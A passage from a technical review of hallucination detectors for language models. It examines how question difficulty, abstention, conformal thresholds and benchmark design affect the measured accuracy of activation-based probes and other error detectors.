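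Penalized scores also have a problem, because they don't deduct points when a model declines to answer. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model refusing every question would have scored 0 and placed fourth of the 36 models in their first test. They consider this unlikely, since the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions and the next most cautious 65%. The broader Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis limits the problem by counting accuracy and hallucination rate separately, with weights of 10% and 5%, but a model that refused every question would still get the full 5% for hallucination rate.

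Kalai and colleagues say that the ideal penalty for a mistake would reflect its likely harm, but that this depends too much on the application and the user to be practical for a general benchmark. Their targets are therefore somewhat arbitrary, which they accept in order to have an objective test.

Three grades also miss much of what matters to a user. Kalai and colleagues list hedging, omitting doubtful details and asking the user a question as other ways to handle uncertainty. In one example from Obeso and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B named the wrong referee for a match. The version with adapters also gave a wrong name, but said that it couldn't confirm the name and that a more reliable source was needed. A strict grader would mark both answers wrong, although the second is less likely to mislead anyone.

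Errors also differ in how much harm they do. When asked how to treat a woman with mania three days after giving birth, the original model suggested a lithium dose too low for acute mania and described the drug as generally compatible with breastfeeding. The version with adapters was less specific and warned that lithium can pass into breast milk. A fixed penalty for wrong answers would count the original model's advice the same as naming the wrong referee.

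## How the trade-off changes from easy to hard questions

A detector that helps on hard questions can do harm on easy ones, where there are few errors to catch and many correct answers to withhold by mistake. Researchers define "hard" in several ways, and a question can be hard by one definition but not by another.

### What makes a question hard

One meaning of "hard" is that people tend to get the question wrong. Test designers measure this with item response theory, which estimates each test taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. A question that only strong students solve gets a high difficulty.

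Difficulty can also mean how rarely a particular model succeeds. To measure it, a tester asks the model the same question $K$ times and counts the correct answers:

$$\hat{s} = \frac{\text{correct answers}}{K}$$

A model that is right in 10 of 50 attempts has a success rate of 20% on that question.

For factual questions, difficulty may instead mean rarity, or how seldom the training text states the fact. The birthdays that Kalai and colleagues analyzed are hard in this sense. Outsiders can seldom measure rarity, because most developers don't publish their training text. Questions that combine facts can also be hard. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), models got some questions about scientists wrong even though they could state both of the required facts when asked for each separately.

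For a filter, the relevant measure of difficulty is the model's own success rate, because it determines how many correct answers the filter could discard. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) compared this rate with human difficulty on about 4,000 problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, for which student results were available. They trained one set of linear probes to predict human difficulty and another to predict the model's success rate, using activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

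At that point, the probe could predict both kinds of difficulty, but it predicted human difficulty better. Across the models tested, the rank correlation between its predictions and the true values was 0.83 to 0.87 for human difficulty and 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's success rate. A rank correlation of 1 means the probe put the problems in exactly the right order, and 0 means its order was unrelated to the true one.

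The gap grew with reasoning. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B has three settings for how long it reasons before answering:

| GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning setting | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with human difficulty | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Correlation with the model's success rate | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| AUROC for predicting success | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Accuracy | 86.6% | 91.4% | 92.0% |

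The last two rows come from other mathematics tests and are for the most common of five answers. As the model reasoned longer, it solved more problems, but its activations before the answer were less useful for predicting which ones it would solve. The correlation between the probe's estimate of model difficulty and human difficulty also fell from about 0.65 to about 0.45. The model kept writing longer solutions to problems that students find hard, including many that it could solve reliably.

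Part of the decline may come from how success rates were measured. Lugoloobi and colleagues had only five attempts per problem for GPT-OSS-20B, compared with 50 for the smaller models. If a model's true success rate is 50%, an estimate from five attempts has a standard error of 22 percentage points. At the high setting, many problems probably had the same score of five out of five, which leaves few differences for a probe to rank. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network also raised the AUROC at the high setting from 0.64 to 0.76, so the activations still held at least some of the information, in a form that is harder for a linear probe to use.

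Even so, the questions people find hard may not be the ones where a filter has the most errors to catch. The evidence covers only mathematics and programming and may not carry over to factual recall, where longer reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned.

### One detector at two levels of difficulty

The detector in the earlier example catches 70% of wrong answers and flags 10% of correct ones. It lowered the score on 1,000 questions of which the model got 90% right. The table shows the results before and after filtering for those questions and for 1,000 hard ones, of which the model gets 20% right. Each wrong answer again carries a 1-point penalty.

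| | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers given | 900 → 810 | 200 → 180 |
| Wrong answers given | 100 → 30 | 800 → 240 |
| Conditional accuracy | 90% → 96% | 20% → 43% |
| Score | 800 → 780 | −600 → −60 |

On the hard questions, the filter removes 560 errors and 20 correct answers, or 28 errors for every correct answer lost. This raises the score by 540 points, but 57% of the remaining answers are wrong, so the operator would score higher by not answering any of the hard questions.

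In both columns, the detector lets through 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, so it triples the ratio of correct to wrong answers. The ratio rises from 9 to 27 on the easy questions and from 0.25 to 0.75 on the hard ones, where wrong answers still outnumber correct ones.

To find where the filter is worth using, let $a$ be the model's accuracy before filtering, $r$ the detector's recall, $f$ its false-alarm rate and $L$ the penalty for a wrong answer. The condition for beating no filter, used earlier for SimpleQA, becomes

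$$L\,r\,(1-a) > f\,a \quad\Longrightarrow\quad a < \frac{Lr}{Lr+f}$$

The condition for beating silence becomes

$$(1-f)\,a > L\,(1-r)(1-a) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad a > \frac{L(1-r)}{L(1-r)+(1-f)}$$

With a penalty of 1, the limits are 0.7/0.8 = 87.5% and 0.3/1.2 = 25%. The filter is therefore the best of the three options only when the model's accuracy is between 25% and 87.5%. Other penalties move the range:

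| Penalty for a wrong answer | Silence is better below | No filter is better above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 7.7% | 63.6% |
| 1 | 25% | 87.5% |
| 3 | 50% | 95.5% |
| 9 | 75% | 98.4% |

With a penalty of 1, filtering answers with a detector helps most on questions the model gets right about half the time. At 50% accuracy, answering everything and answering nothing both score 0. The filter's advantage shrinks steadily as accuracy approaches 0% or 100%, because answering nothing becomes nearly as good on the hardest questions and answering everything becomes nearly as good on the easiest.

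### When the error rates change with difficulty

This calculation assumes that recall and the false alarm rate stay the same as questions get harder, but they may not if the threshold is fixed. A detector that responds to difficulty at all will tend to score both right and wrong answers higher on hard questions, so both rates will rise.

In an invented example, a detector gives each answer either a 4% or an 84% chance of being wrong, and both figures are accurate. It gives the high score to 75 of the 1,000 easy answers and to 950 of the 1,000 hard ones. The threshold is 0.5, which is the right one for a penalty of 1.

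| | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers withheld | 63 of 100 | 798 of 800 |
| Correct answers withheld | 12 of 900 | 152 of 200 |
| Recall | 63% | 99.8% |
| False-alarm rate | 1.3% | 76% |
| Score | 800 → 851 | −600 → 46 |

This detector does better than either withholding every answer or showing every answer, on both easy and hard questions, as the threshold rule from the earlier section would predict for calibrated scores. But to do so, it withholds three quarters of the correct answers to hard questions. The detector with fixed rates withheld 90 correct answers on the easy questions and 20 on the hard ones, while this one withholds 12 and 152. We can't tell whether a detector will withhold more correct answers on easy questions or on hard ones without knowing how its rates change with difficulty.

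The SimpleQA results fit the second pattern better. With Llama-3.3-70B and a threshold of 0.5, the detector flagged 55% of the correct answers, far above the 10% in the fixed-rate example. Obeso and colleagues give recall figures for other datasets, but they chose a new threshold for each dataset so that the false-alarm rate was always 10%. Their figures therefore show how recall changes between datasets at that false-alarm rate, but not how recall and the false-alarm rate change when the threshold is fixed.

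Recall can also vary widely within one dataset. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) tested a detector on questions about financial documents and found that it missed 5.3% of one type of hallucination and 46.8% of another. Question and document length made almost no difference. But some questions had much higher miss rates than others across types of hallucination, which suggests that something about the topic or the source document made errors harder to detect. Miss rates alone don't show whether the same questions also produced more false alarms.

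*The Detectability Gap* (2026) found a similar spread with a detector that uses the model's behavior, such as the consistency of its answers. On TriviaQA, with the threshold set to allow at most 30% false alarms, the detector caught 66% of errors overall, but 58% of one type and 92% of another.

Harder tasks don't always make detection worse. In *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026), a detector for faulty calls to software tools had an AUROC of 0.926 when the call needed one parameter and 0.971 when it needed two. A separate judge model did slightly worse with two parameters (0.880) than with one (0.896).

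Errors on the scientist questions were at best somewhat easier to detect when Llama-3.1-8B had proved able to state the relevant facts, and detection was poor even then. Azaria and Mitchell's type of detector reached an AUROC of 0.67 on those questions and 0.66 on the full set. The best of the activation-based detectors reached 0.73 and 0.65, respectively. Semantic entropy was close to chance on both sets.

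None of these results includes both recall and false alarms at a single threshold for factual questions of different difficulty. No one seems to have measured this directly for detectors that read activations. Doing so would require asking the model each question many times, grouping the questions by success rate, and counting missed errors and false alarms in each group at the same threshold. The easiest and hardest groups would need a lot of data. If a model is right 98% of the time, 1,000 answers contain only about 20 errors, and a recall of 70% measured on 20 errors is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way.

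### Questions that the tests leave out

Some tests remove the questions that would show the effect of difficulty. For TriviaQA, Obeso and colleagues sampled five answers to each question and kept the question only if all five were correct or all five were wrong. They then balanced the set to have equal numbers of each. The filtering gives cleaner labels, because no single label describes a question that the model only sometimes gets right.

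It also removes most of the questions of intermediate difficulty. If a model answers a question correctly with probability $s$ on each attempt, the question survives with probability

$$s^5 + (1-s)^5$$

| Chance of a correct answer | Chance that the question stays in the test | Label if it stays |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | Almost always correct |
| 80% | 33% | Almost always correct |
| 50% | 6% | Correct or wrong equally often |
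| 20% | 33% | Almost always wrong |
| 5% | 77% | Almost always wrong |

The selection keeps only one in 16 of the questions that the model answers correctly half the time, although a filter can help most on these questions. It also removes nearly every correct answer to a hard question and nearly every wrong answer to an easy one. For example, a question with a 20% success rate enters the test as a correct example only once in 3,125 times.

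The remaining comparison is largely between correct answers to easy questions and wrong answers to hard ones. A detector could score well by recognizing hard questions, without judging the answers at all. The TriviaQA scores are therefore weak evidence about whether a detector would keep a rare correct answer to a hard question, and such answers are among those a user would most regret losing.

Balancing the test set has a separate effect, because the share of flagged answers that are wrong depends on how often the model is wrong. For Llama-3.1-8B, the linear probe caught 76% of wrong TriviaQA answers at a 10% false-alarm rate. In the balanced test, about 88% of the answers it flagged were wrong. If the same rates held for a model that was right 90% of the time, only 46% of the flagged answers would be wrong. An operator who looked only at the balanced test would therefore greatly underestimate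 how many correct answers are lost for each error caught.

### A separate threshold for each level of difficulty

An operator who wants to limit errors on hard questions in particular can set a separate threshold for each level of difficulty. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (July 2026) tested a way to do this with a statistical guarantee in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*. Like Geifman and El-Yaniv's method, theirs uses labeled answers to find a threshold that keeps the error rate under a cap. It does this separately for easy, medium and hard questions, then for broader groups up to the full set. An answer that fails the threshold for its own level is checked against the broader group's threshold, which the method sets using only the answers left over from the narrower groups.

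The method is meant to keep the error rate among the answers given under the cap in every group at once, with 95% confidence. Each additional group is another chance for the guarantee to fail, so the method divides the permitted 5% chance of failure among the groups, which gives each of five groups 1%. This split increases the amount of labeled data needed. To guarantee an error rate under 10%, a single group needs at least 29 labeled answers even if none is wrong, and each of five groups needs at least 44.

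Salem and colleagues set a 10% cap on the overall error rate for ARC Challenge, a set of 1,172 multiple-choice science questions. They scored each answer by the probability that the model gave to its chosen option, not by reading its activations. They repeated each test on 500 random splits of the questions and counted how often the error rate exceeded the cap.

| Model | Thresholds | Coverage | Selective risk | Splits above the cap |
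|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | One for all questions | 84.9% | 7.0% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | By difficulty | 47.8% | 1.8% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | One for all questions | 69.5% | 6.7% | 9.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | By difficulty | 47.5% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | One for all questions | 29.4% | 5.4% | 9.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | By difficulty | 8.4% | 2.5% | 3.0% |

Using separate thresholds by difficulty reduced coverage by 37 percentage points for Qwen and 22 for Llama. Per 100 questions, Qwen gave about 79 correct answers and 6 wrong ones with a single threshold, and about 47 correct and 1 wrong with separate thresholds, so it lost 32 correct answers to avoid 5 errors. For Qwen, separate thresholds are worth using only if a wrong answer does more than about six times as much harm as a correct one does good. For Llama, the break-even point is about five times.

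The strict guarantee applies to a version of the method that uses different labeled answers for each level of the hierarchy. The version in the table reuses the same answers across levels, which gives more coverage but weakens the guarantee, possibly by a lot on a dataset as small as ARC. The zeros also come from only 500 splits, which is too few to rule out a true failure rate of about 0.6%.

The case for several thresholds is strongest when the mix of questions changes. Salem and colleagues calibrated on equal shares of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested on a set in which half were hard. With one threshold, Qwen exceeded the cap in 47% of splits and Llama in 32%. With a threshold for each difficulty level, neither exceeded it. This test was partly circular, because the same confidence score defined difficulty and set the thresholds. In a fairer test that defined difficulty by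 a different model's confidence, one threshold exceeded the cap in 31% to 39% of splits across the three models, and separate thresholds did so in 2% to 7%.

However, Salem and colleagues acknowledge that separate thresholds mostly helped by making the system answer less. When they tightened the single threshold until the system gave as many answers as it did with separate thresholds, the single threshold controlled each group's error rate about as well in five of six comparisons. Using separate thresholds still provides a way to find a safe operating point without already knowing how strict to be.

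A threshold chosen at one level of difficulty also works poorly at another. For Qwen, a threshold fitted on easy questions gave a 23.3% error rate on questions that were hard for another model, more than twice the cap. A threshold fitted on hard questions withheld every answer to the easy questions, although the model could have answered them all with an error rate of 0.8%. When calibration and testing both used only hard questions, no threshold met the cap and the system answered nothing, so an operator who requires a low error rate on hard questions may get no answers to them.

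When the detector's scores are accurate probabilities, using one threshold for all difficulty levels still maximizes the total score, although the released answers may be wrong more often on hard questions than on easy ones. Capping the error rate at each difficulty level is a different goal, and meeting it can mean withholding answers that would have improved the total score.

It is also uncertain how well the method would work with a detector that reads activations. On Qwen, Salem and colleagues tried a linear probe with a single threshold, and the system answered only 5% of the questions, compared with 85% when it used the option probabilities. They attribute this to poor calibration, but capping risk requires only a good ranking of the answers. The probe probably ranked too many wrong answers among the most reliable, or gave too many answers nearly the same score. Better probes might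 do much better, though this test doesn't show that they would.

### Hard questions and unanswerable ones

Some questions have no correct answer that the model could give, because they rest on a false premise, leave out necessary information or ask about something nobody knows. Withholding an answer to one of these can't deprive the user of a correct answer, but withholding an answer to a hard question might. If a test mixes the two kinds, a filter may appear to remove errors while withholding almost no correct answers, just because it catches the unanswerable questions. It would still withhold as many correct answers to the hard questions as before.

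*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 datasets of questions where abstaining is often the right response, including questions with unknown answers, missing details, false premises, subjective answers and outdated information. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Training models to reason made them worse at it, by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, where such training usually improves performance. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so current ones may abstain better or worse.

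*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) tested reasoning models on problems that have no solution. The models' internal states differed between solvable and unsolvable problems, but the models often failed to abstain on the unsolvable ones.

Llama-3.1-8B shows a similar gap on SelfAware, a set of 2,338 answerable questions and 1,031 unanswerable ones, such as predictions about the future and matters of opinion. A linear probe on the activations at the end of the question, at layer 15 of 32, told the two kinds apart with 97.4% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each kind). The model itself abstained on only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions and about 27% of the answerable ones, so its refusals were almost unrelated to whether a question could be answered.

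The 97.4% probably overstates what the probe had learned. The answerable questions came from existing trivia and search datasets, while the unanswerable ones were compiled separately for SelfAware, so a probe could distinguish many of them by style or subject. For example, a question that begins "What will happen" looks different from a trivia question whether or not the model has any internal sign that it lacks an answer. The abstention rates are approximate because a small language model classified the replies and a person checked only 15 of them.

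*Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (Lavi, Milo and Geva, 2026) uses a setting where style matters less. The model gets a passage and a question, and the question counts as unanswerable if the passage doesn't contain the answer. One example pairs a passage about a soccer league with a question about when the NBA introduced the three-point line, which is well known but not in the passage.

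Their method averages the activations for unanswerable questions and subtracts the average for answerable ones:

$$\mathbf{v} = \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{unanswerable}} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{answerable}}$$

This gives one candidate direction for each layer and token position. To choose among them, Lavi and colleagues added each one to the model's activations and kept the one that most increased the probability of the reply "unanswerable". The choice depends on how a direction changes the model's behavior as well as how it separates the two sets of examples. A new question's score is how far its activation extends along the chosen direction.

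On RepLiQA, a dataset of invented documents that the model can't have memorized, Llama-3-8B abstained on 15% of the unanswerable questions without special instructions and on 42% when told to abstain if the passage lacked the answer. The direction identified 96% of the unanswerable questions, and a logistic regression on the activations identified 98%.

The direction transferred better than the logistic regression to unfamiliar data. On datasets they hadn't been trained on, the logistic regression's recall fell by about 30 percentage points and the direction's by about 7, averaged over four datasets and two models. However, the direction's threshold sometimes transferred poorly. A direction learned for Llama from MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, caught only 18.5% of unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0, a set based on Wikipedia. Adjusting the threshold alone raised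 this to 78.1%. The score still separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well.

A detector of this kind can complement one trained to catch wrong answers, but can't replace it. It may detect that a passage doesn't say when the NBA added the three-point line, but it can't be expected to flag a wrong date when the passage contains the right one. It also can't identify which hard questions the model will answer correctly. If a filter's false-alarm rate rises with difficulty, those are the correct answers it is most likely to withhold.

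## Testing whether the detector judges the answer or only the question

Suppose users ask a model two questions equally often. The model answers the easy one correctly 90% of the time and the hard one 10% of the time. A detector gives every answer to the easy question a 10% chance of being wrong and every answer to the hard one a 90% chance, whatever the model wrote.

| | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Detector score |
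|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question, asked 100 times | 90 | 10 | 0.1 for all |
| Hard question, asked 100 times | 10 | 90 | 0.9 for all |

The 100 correct and 100 wrong answers make 10,000 pairs. The detector orders 8,100 of these correctly and 100 incorrectly. The other 1,800 are ties, which count as half, so the AUROC is (8,100 + 900)/10,000 = 0.90. The scores are also perfectly calibrated. But if we compare only answers to the same question, every pair is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5.

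This detector is still useful. With a threshold of 0.5, it withholds 90 of the 100 wrong answers and 10 of the 100 correct ones, and conditional accuracy rises from 50% to 90%. An operator could also use it to send the hard question to a stronger model. But it can't pick the correct answer from several attempts at one question. If the model tries the hard question ten times, there is a 65% chance that at least one attempt is correct, but choosing by the detector's score succeeds only 10% of the time, the same as choosing at random.

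A detector that scores only the question flags either every answer to that question or none, so it withholds all the correct answers to a question it scores as hard. To keep some of them, a detector has to use information about the answer itself.

A detector that reads the activations after the model has answered may still judge only the question, because those activations also carry information from the question. On TriviaQA, the detector by Bhatnagar and colleagues got most of its accuracy from the question alone. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) argues that cues in the question inflated some earlier results, including Azaria and Mitchell's.

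### Pairs within a question and pairs across questions

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, splits the AUROC into two parts:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

The pooled AUROC is the usual one, computed over all answers together. $\lambda$ is the share of pairs of one correct and one wrong answer in which both answers are to the same question. In the example above, $\lambda$ is 0.18, the within-question AUROC is 0.5 and the between-question AUROC is 0.988, which again gives a pooled AUROC of 0.90.

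If a test has only one answer per question, $\lambda$ is zero and the pooled AUROC contains no comparison between answers to the same question. Differences in question difficulty alone could then produce even a high AUROC. The TriviaQA test by Obeso and colleagues has the same limitation, because they left out every question that had both correct and wrong answers.

The within-question AUROC has to be calculated separately, because sampling more answers doesn't fix the pooled figure. Most pairs still compare answers to different questions. One of Bulut's datasets has 256 attempts at each of 128 mathematics problems, yet judging by the published failure counts, less than 1% of its pairs compare two attempts at the same problem.

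Bulut also measured how well difficulty alone can predict errors, by scoring each attempt with the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem. This score uses neither the text of the question nor anything in the attempt. On 192,315 solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a large open reasoning model, it had an AUROC of 0.873 [95% interval 0.870, 0.876], although for 92% of the problems it was based on only one other attempt. On graduate-level science questions answered by Llama-3.3-70B, it reached 0.917 [0.875, 0.938].

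Published probes that predict whether a model's reasoning will succeed have AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.95. The difficulty score's AUROC falls within this range, so the probes' AUROCs don't rule out that they measure only difficulty.

### Comparing answers to the same question

Bulut then reconstructed one of the published results, in which a probe predicted success from the first few tokens of a model's reasoning. The model was R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. After four tokens, the probe's pooled AUROC was 0.849 [0.735, 0.919] on 1,024 attempts, close to the published 0.84.

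When comparing attempts at the same problem, the same probe scored 0.496 [0.466, 0.527], no better than chance. This test used 5,632 attempts at the 22 problems with enough of both successes and failures, which account for 94% of all failures. The probe did no better at the other nine points tested, up to 512 tokens. The AUROC pooled across problems also fell to 0.586 after 16 tokens and stayed near 0.55 from 32 tokens on. Bulut attributes this to the probe picking up a trace of the question that fades as the model writes.

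A probe trained on pooled data might miss a weak signal about the attempt because a problem's difficulty is much easier to learn. To check, Bulut subtracted each problem's average activation before training. The probe was still at chance after four tokens and reached 0.556 [0.522, 0.588] after 32. Separate probes for each problem did well on three of the 22 problems, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.92 after four tokens, but those three had only 84 of the 2,178 failures. On two of those problems, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, apparently because the model had answered without reasoning. Bulut ran these checks after seeing the main results. The activations also came from a compressed copy of the model, which could have hidden a weak signal.

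*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) did find a signal within questions. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and is "looped": it runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. It answered artificial logic questions about whether a statement is true, false or unknown given a few facts and rules. The probe read the activations for the question and the first 48 tokens of the answer, and Kirin excluded answers that stated a conclusion within those tokens.

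Among 73 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer to the same question, the probe ranked the correct answer higher in 74% [63.6%, 83.1%]. Ranking by the model's token probabilities together with features of the question put the correct answer higher in 52%. In a larger check on 237 pairs, the probe ranked the correct answer higher in 71% [64.6%, 76.7%].

Much of this signal seems to come from how early an answer states its conclusion. In 185 of the 237 pairs, the wrong answer stated its conclusion earlier than the correct one, and the probe was right in 76% of those. In the other 52 pairs, it was right 52% of the time. The short failed attempts in two of Bulut's problems look similar. A classifier that only counted words in the same 48 tokens did about as well (75% of the 73 pairs), so activations weren't needed to detect the signal.

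Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, tested probes on finished programs from six diffusion language models, which fill in a partly blank text over several passes instead of writing one token after another. For each programming problem, they compared programs that passed the tests with programs that failed. The within-problem AUROC peaked at about 0.68 for the weakest model and 0.82 for the strongest.

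Passing and failing programs may differ in style, so Miglani and colleagues also made small changes to programs, such as replacing "<" with "<=". DiffuCoder-7B's activations still distinguished working programs from broken ones, with an AUROC of 0.670 on 392 altered MBPP+ programs and 0.692 on 334 from HumanEval+. The difficulty of the problems can't explain this result, and style hardly can because the changes were so small.

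The table collects the within-question results for generated answers.

| Task and model | What the probe read | Within-question AUROC | Size of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | First 4 tokens | 0.496 [0.466, 0.527] | 5,632 attempts, 22 problems |
| Logic, Ouro-RLTT | First 48 tokens | 0.740 [0.636, 0.831] | 73 pairs, 43 questions |
| Logic, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | First 32 tokens | 0.57 [0.462, 0.673] | 102 pairs |
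| School mathematics, Ouro-RLTT | First 96 tokens | 0.53 [0.450, 0.613] | 253 pairs, 93 problems |
| Programming, DiffuCoder-7B | Finished program | 0.842 | 95 attempts, 19 problems |
| Programming, Qwen2.5-Coder | Finished program | 0.677 | 448 attempts, 56 problems |

The last two rows have no intervals because Miglani and colleagues say their uncertainty estimates don't support claims of significance. They also chose the best layer using the same scores they report, which makes the probes look somewhat better than they are. The model's own output probabilities did about as well as the probe in both rows, with AUROCs of 0.838 for DiffuCoder and 0.703 for Qwen2.5-Coder.

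None of these tests covers short factual answers, where a wrong answer may look just like a correct one. *Inside-Out* (2025) proposes a within-question test for facts that measures whether a probe ranks the correct answer above all the plausible wrong ones. The paper argues that a probe can classify single statements well by detecting the model's uncertainty, and that recognizing a wrong answer doesn't require knowing the right one.

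### What activations add to simpler signals

Even with only one answer per question, a tester can build the best possible predictor from the question and the visible output, then check whether adding activations improves it. Bulut did this in a test planned in advance, using two small models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B. The baseline used the problem's official difficulty level, its topic, some statistics of its text and which model was answering. Bulut then added 15 measurements of output probabilities and activations from the first 512 tokens of reasoning.

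Kirin made a similar comparison on the logic questions. On an initial set, the activations had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token probabilities alone. Kirin then used 1,164 new questions and added question features, such as the length of the proof, to the token-probability baseline. This baseline scored 0.681 and the activations 0.683.

In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) built the most complete baseline, which combines the text of the prompt, the text and format of the response, the token probabilities and the agreement between repeated samples. They tested it on two cybersecurity tasks. In one, the model has to recall the catalog number of a known attack technique or software weakness, and an answer counts as wrong if it contains a number that doesn't exist. In the other, the model answers about 1,750 multiple-choice questions.

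| Task and model | Baseline AUROC | With activations | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, two small models | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.026 [−0.054, 0.167] |
| Logic, Ouro-RLTT | 0.681 | 0.734 | 0.053 [−0.006, 0.109] |
| Catalog numbers, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.989 | 0.991 | 0.002 [0.001, 0.003] |
| Catalog numbers, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.971 | 0.975 | 0.004 [0.001, 0.008] |
| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.820 | 0.849 | 0.029 [0.019, 0.039] |
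| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.747 | 0.806 | 0.060 [0.045, 0.075] |

The mathematics result is too uncertain to be very useful, because it rests on 33 solutions and is consistent with either no gain or a large one. The logic result is borderline. When Kirin varied an arbitrary detail of how the questions were split for training, the interval excluded zero in 16 of 31 runs.

The gains on catalog numbers are tiny, but the baseline left almost no room for improvement. Activations alone had an AUROC of 0.944 for Qwen, while the catalog number alone gave 0.983. The same number could appear in both the training and the test data, so a text classifier could learn which numbers are fake. The baseline might do much worse on numbers it had never seen, but Li and colleagues say their data can't settle this. The activations closed about 14% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect AUROC of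 1 on catalog numbers, and 16% to 24% on multiple choice, so the tasks differ less by this measure than they do in raw gains.

The size of a gain also depends on how good the baseline is. Llama usually explained its choice on multiple-choice questions, but the baseline at first included only the text of the chosen option. When the full response was added, the gain from activations fell from 0.060 to 0.039 [0.026, 0.052], so some of the information the activations seemed to add was already in the explanation.

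These gains could come from information about the answer, or from how difficult the question is for this particular model, which the question's text may not reveal. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, isolated the second kind of information by training a probe on activations from the end of the prompt, before the model began to answer. The probe had to beat the best of four classifiers that used only the question's text and labels such as its subject.

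For Qwen3-1.7B, on 784 questions, the probe was 2.4 percentage points more accurate at predicting correctness than the best of these classifiers, which is within the noise. On the questions about obscure facts, it was 2.5 points worse. For Llama 3.2 3B, on balanced samples from TriviaQA and PopQA (another set of factual questions), the probe was 21 to 25 points better. When Kazei applied the Llama probe to a different dataset, it kept about 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common outcome.

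Kazei notes that Meta trained the Llama 3 models to decline questions that they would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly, and that the published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar. This training may be why Llama's activations are more informative, but nobody has tested that by training the same model with and without it. The Llama results also come from a single sample of 800 questions per dataset, and Qwen3-1.7B graded the answers. Still, many detector studies rely on Llama models, so their results may be better than an operator would get with another model family.

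A probe like this one measures more than general question difficulty, because its score reflects which questions a particular model can answer correctly. But it gives every answer to the same question the same score, so its within-question AUROC is 0.5, as in the opening example.

### Benchmarks that give the answer away

Comparing answers to the same question only helps if the model wrote both. Some test sets instead pair a correct answer with a false one written for the test. The false answers may be worded differently from the correct ones, and a detector can then succeed by recognizing the wording.

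*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) checked six datasets for this problem. In four of them, the prompt contained the answer text. A control used only the text, scoring how closely the wording of the false answer matched the reference answer. It had an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, a widely used set of question-and-answer pairs generated with ChatGPT. It scored 0.89 on a legal dataset, 0.71 on a medical one and 0.69 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The control can't be used as a detector because it needs the reference answer. Still, its score on HaluEval means that a probe with a similar score there may not be detecting anything about truth.

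Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own detector measures how activations change between layers. It is also called DRIFT, but is unrelated to Bhatnagar and colleagues' detector of the same name. It scored 0.96 on HaluEval with Llama-3.3-70B, but only 0.62 when the model wrote the answers itself.

Some results held up on HaluBench, where Hussain and Kantarcioglu say the answers are freely generated. Their detector and Azaria and Mitchell's design both scored 0.91 with Llama-3.3-70B and averaged 0.88 over twelve models, while most methods that don't learn from correctness labels scored below 0.7. However, the text control's HaluBench score is 0.77 in the results table but about 0.50 in a figure in the same paper. If 0.77 is right, wording may explain much of this result too.

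On RAGTruth, the set of responses based on documents, both of those probes scored slightly below chance. Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that every method failed there, with AUROCs of 0.43 to 0.57, but their own table lists a score of 0.78 for a probe that uses the variation in activations across ten samples. The conclusion also conflicts with the results of Rathmayr and colleagues, whose probes did well on the same benchmark after training on about 15,000 responses. Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained on only 400 (80% of 500). The *PARALLAX* detector takes in about 49,000 numbers per response, so 400 examples may have been too few to find a signal that was there.

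### How much of the signal is difficulty

The difficulty of the question explains predictions made early in a model's reasoning better than the correctness of the answer does. Bulut's within-problem test is the largest covered here, and its interval is consistent with at most a small average effect after four tokens. Kirin's positive result comes from one model on one artificial task, and the same test was inconclusive on school mathematics and on a closely related model.

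The evidence for a signal about the answer itself is stronger when the answer is finished. The altered programs are the most convincing case, because the problem was the same and the text nearly identical. Still, an AUROC of 0.67 or 0.69 is modest, and well below the figures usually reported for detectors when all questions are pooled. The signal is probably stronger in finished answers because two attempts at the same problem may barely differ after four tokens.

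It is less clear that detectors need activations to get this signal. Output probabilities matched activations on the programs, and a word counter matched them on the logic questions. The multiple-choice results are the best evidence that activations add information, but they include only one answer per question, so they can't show whether that information is about the answer or the question.

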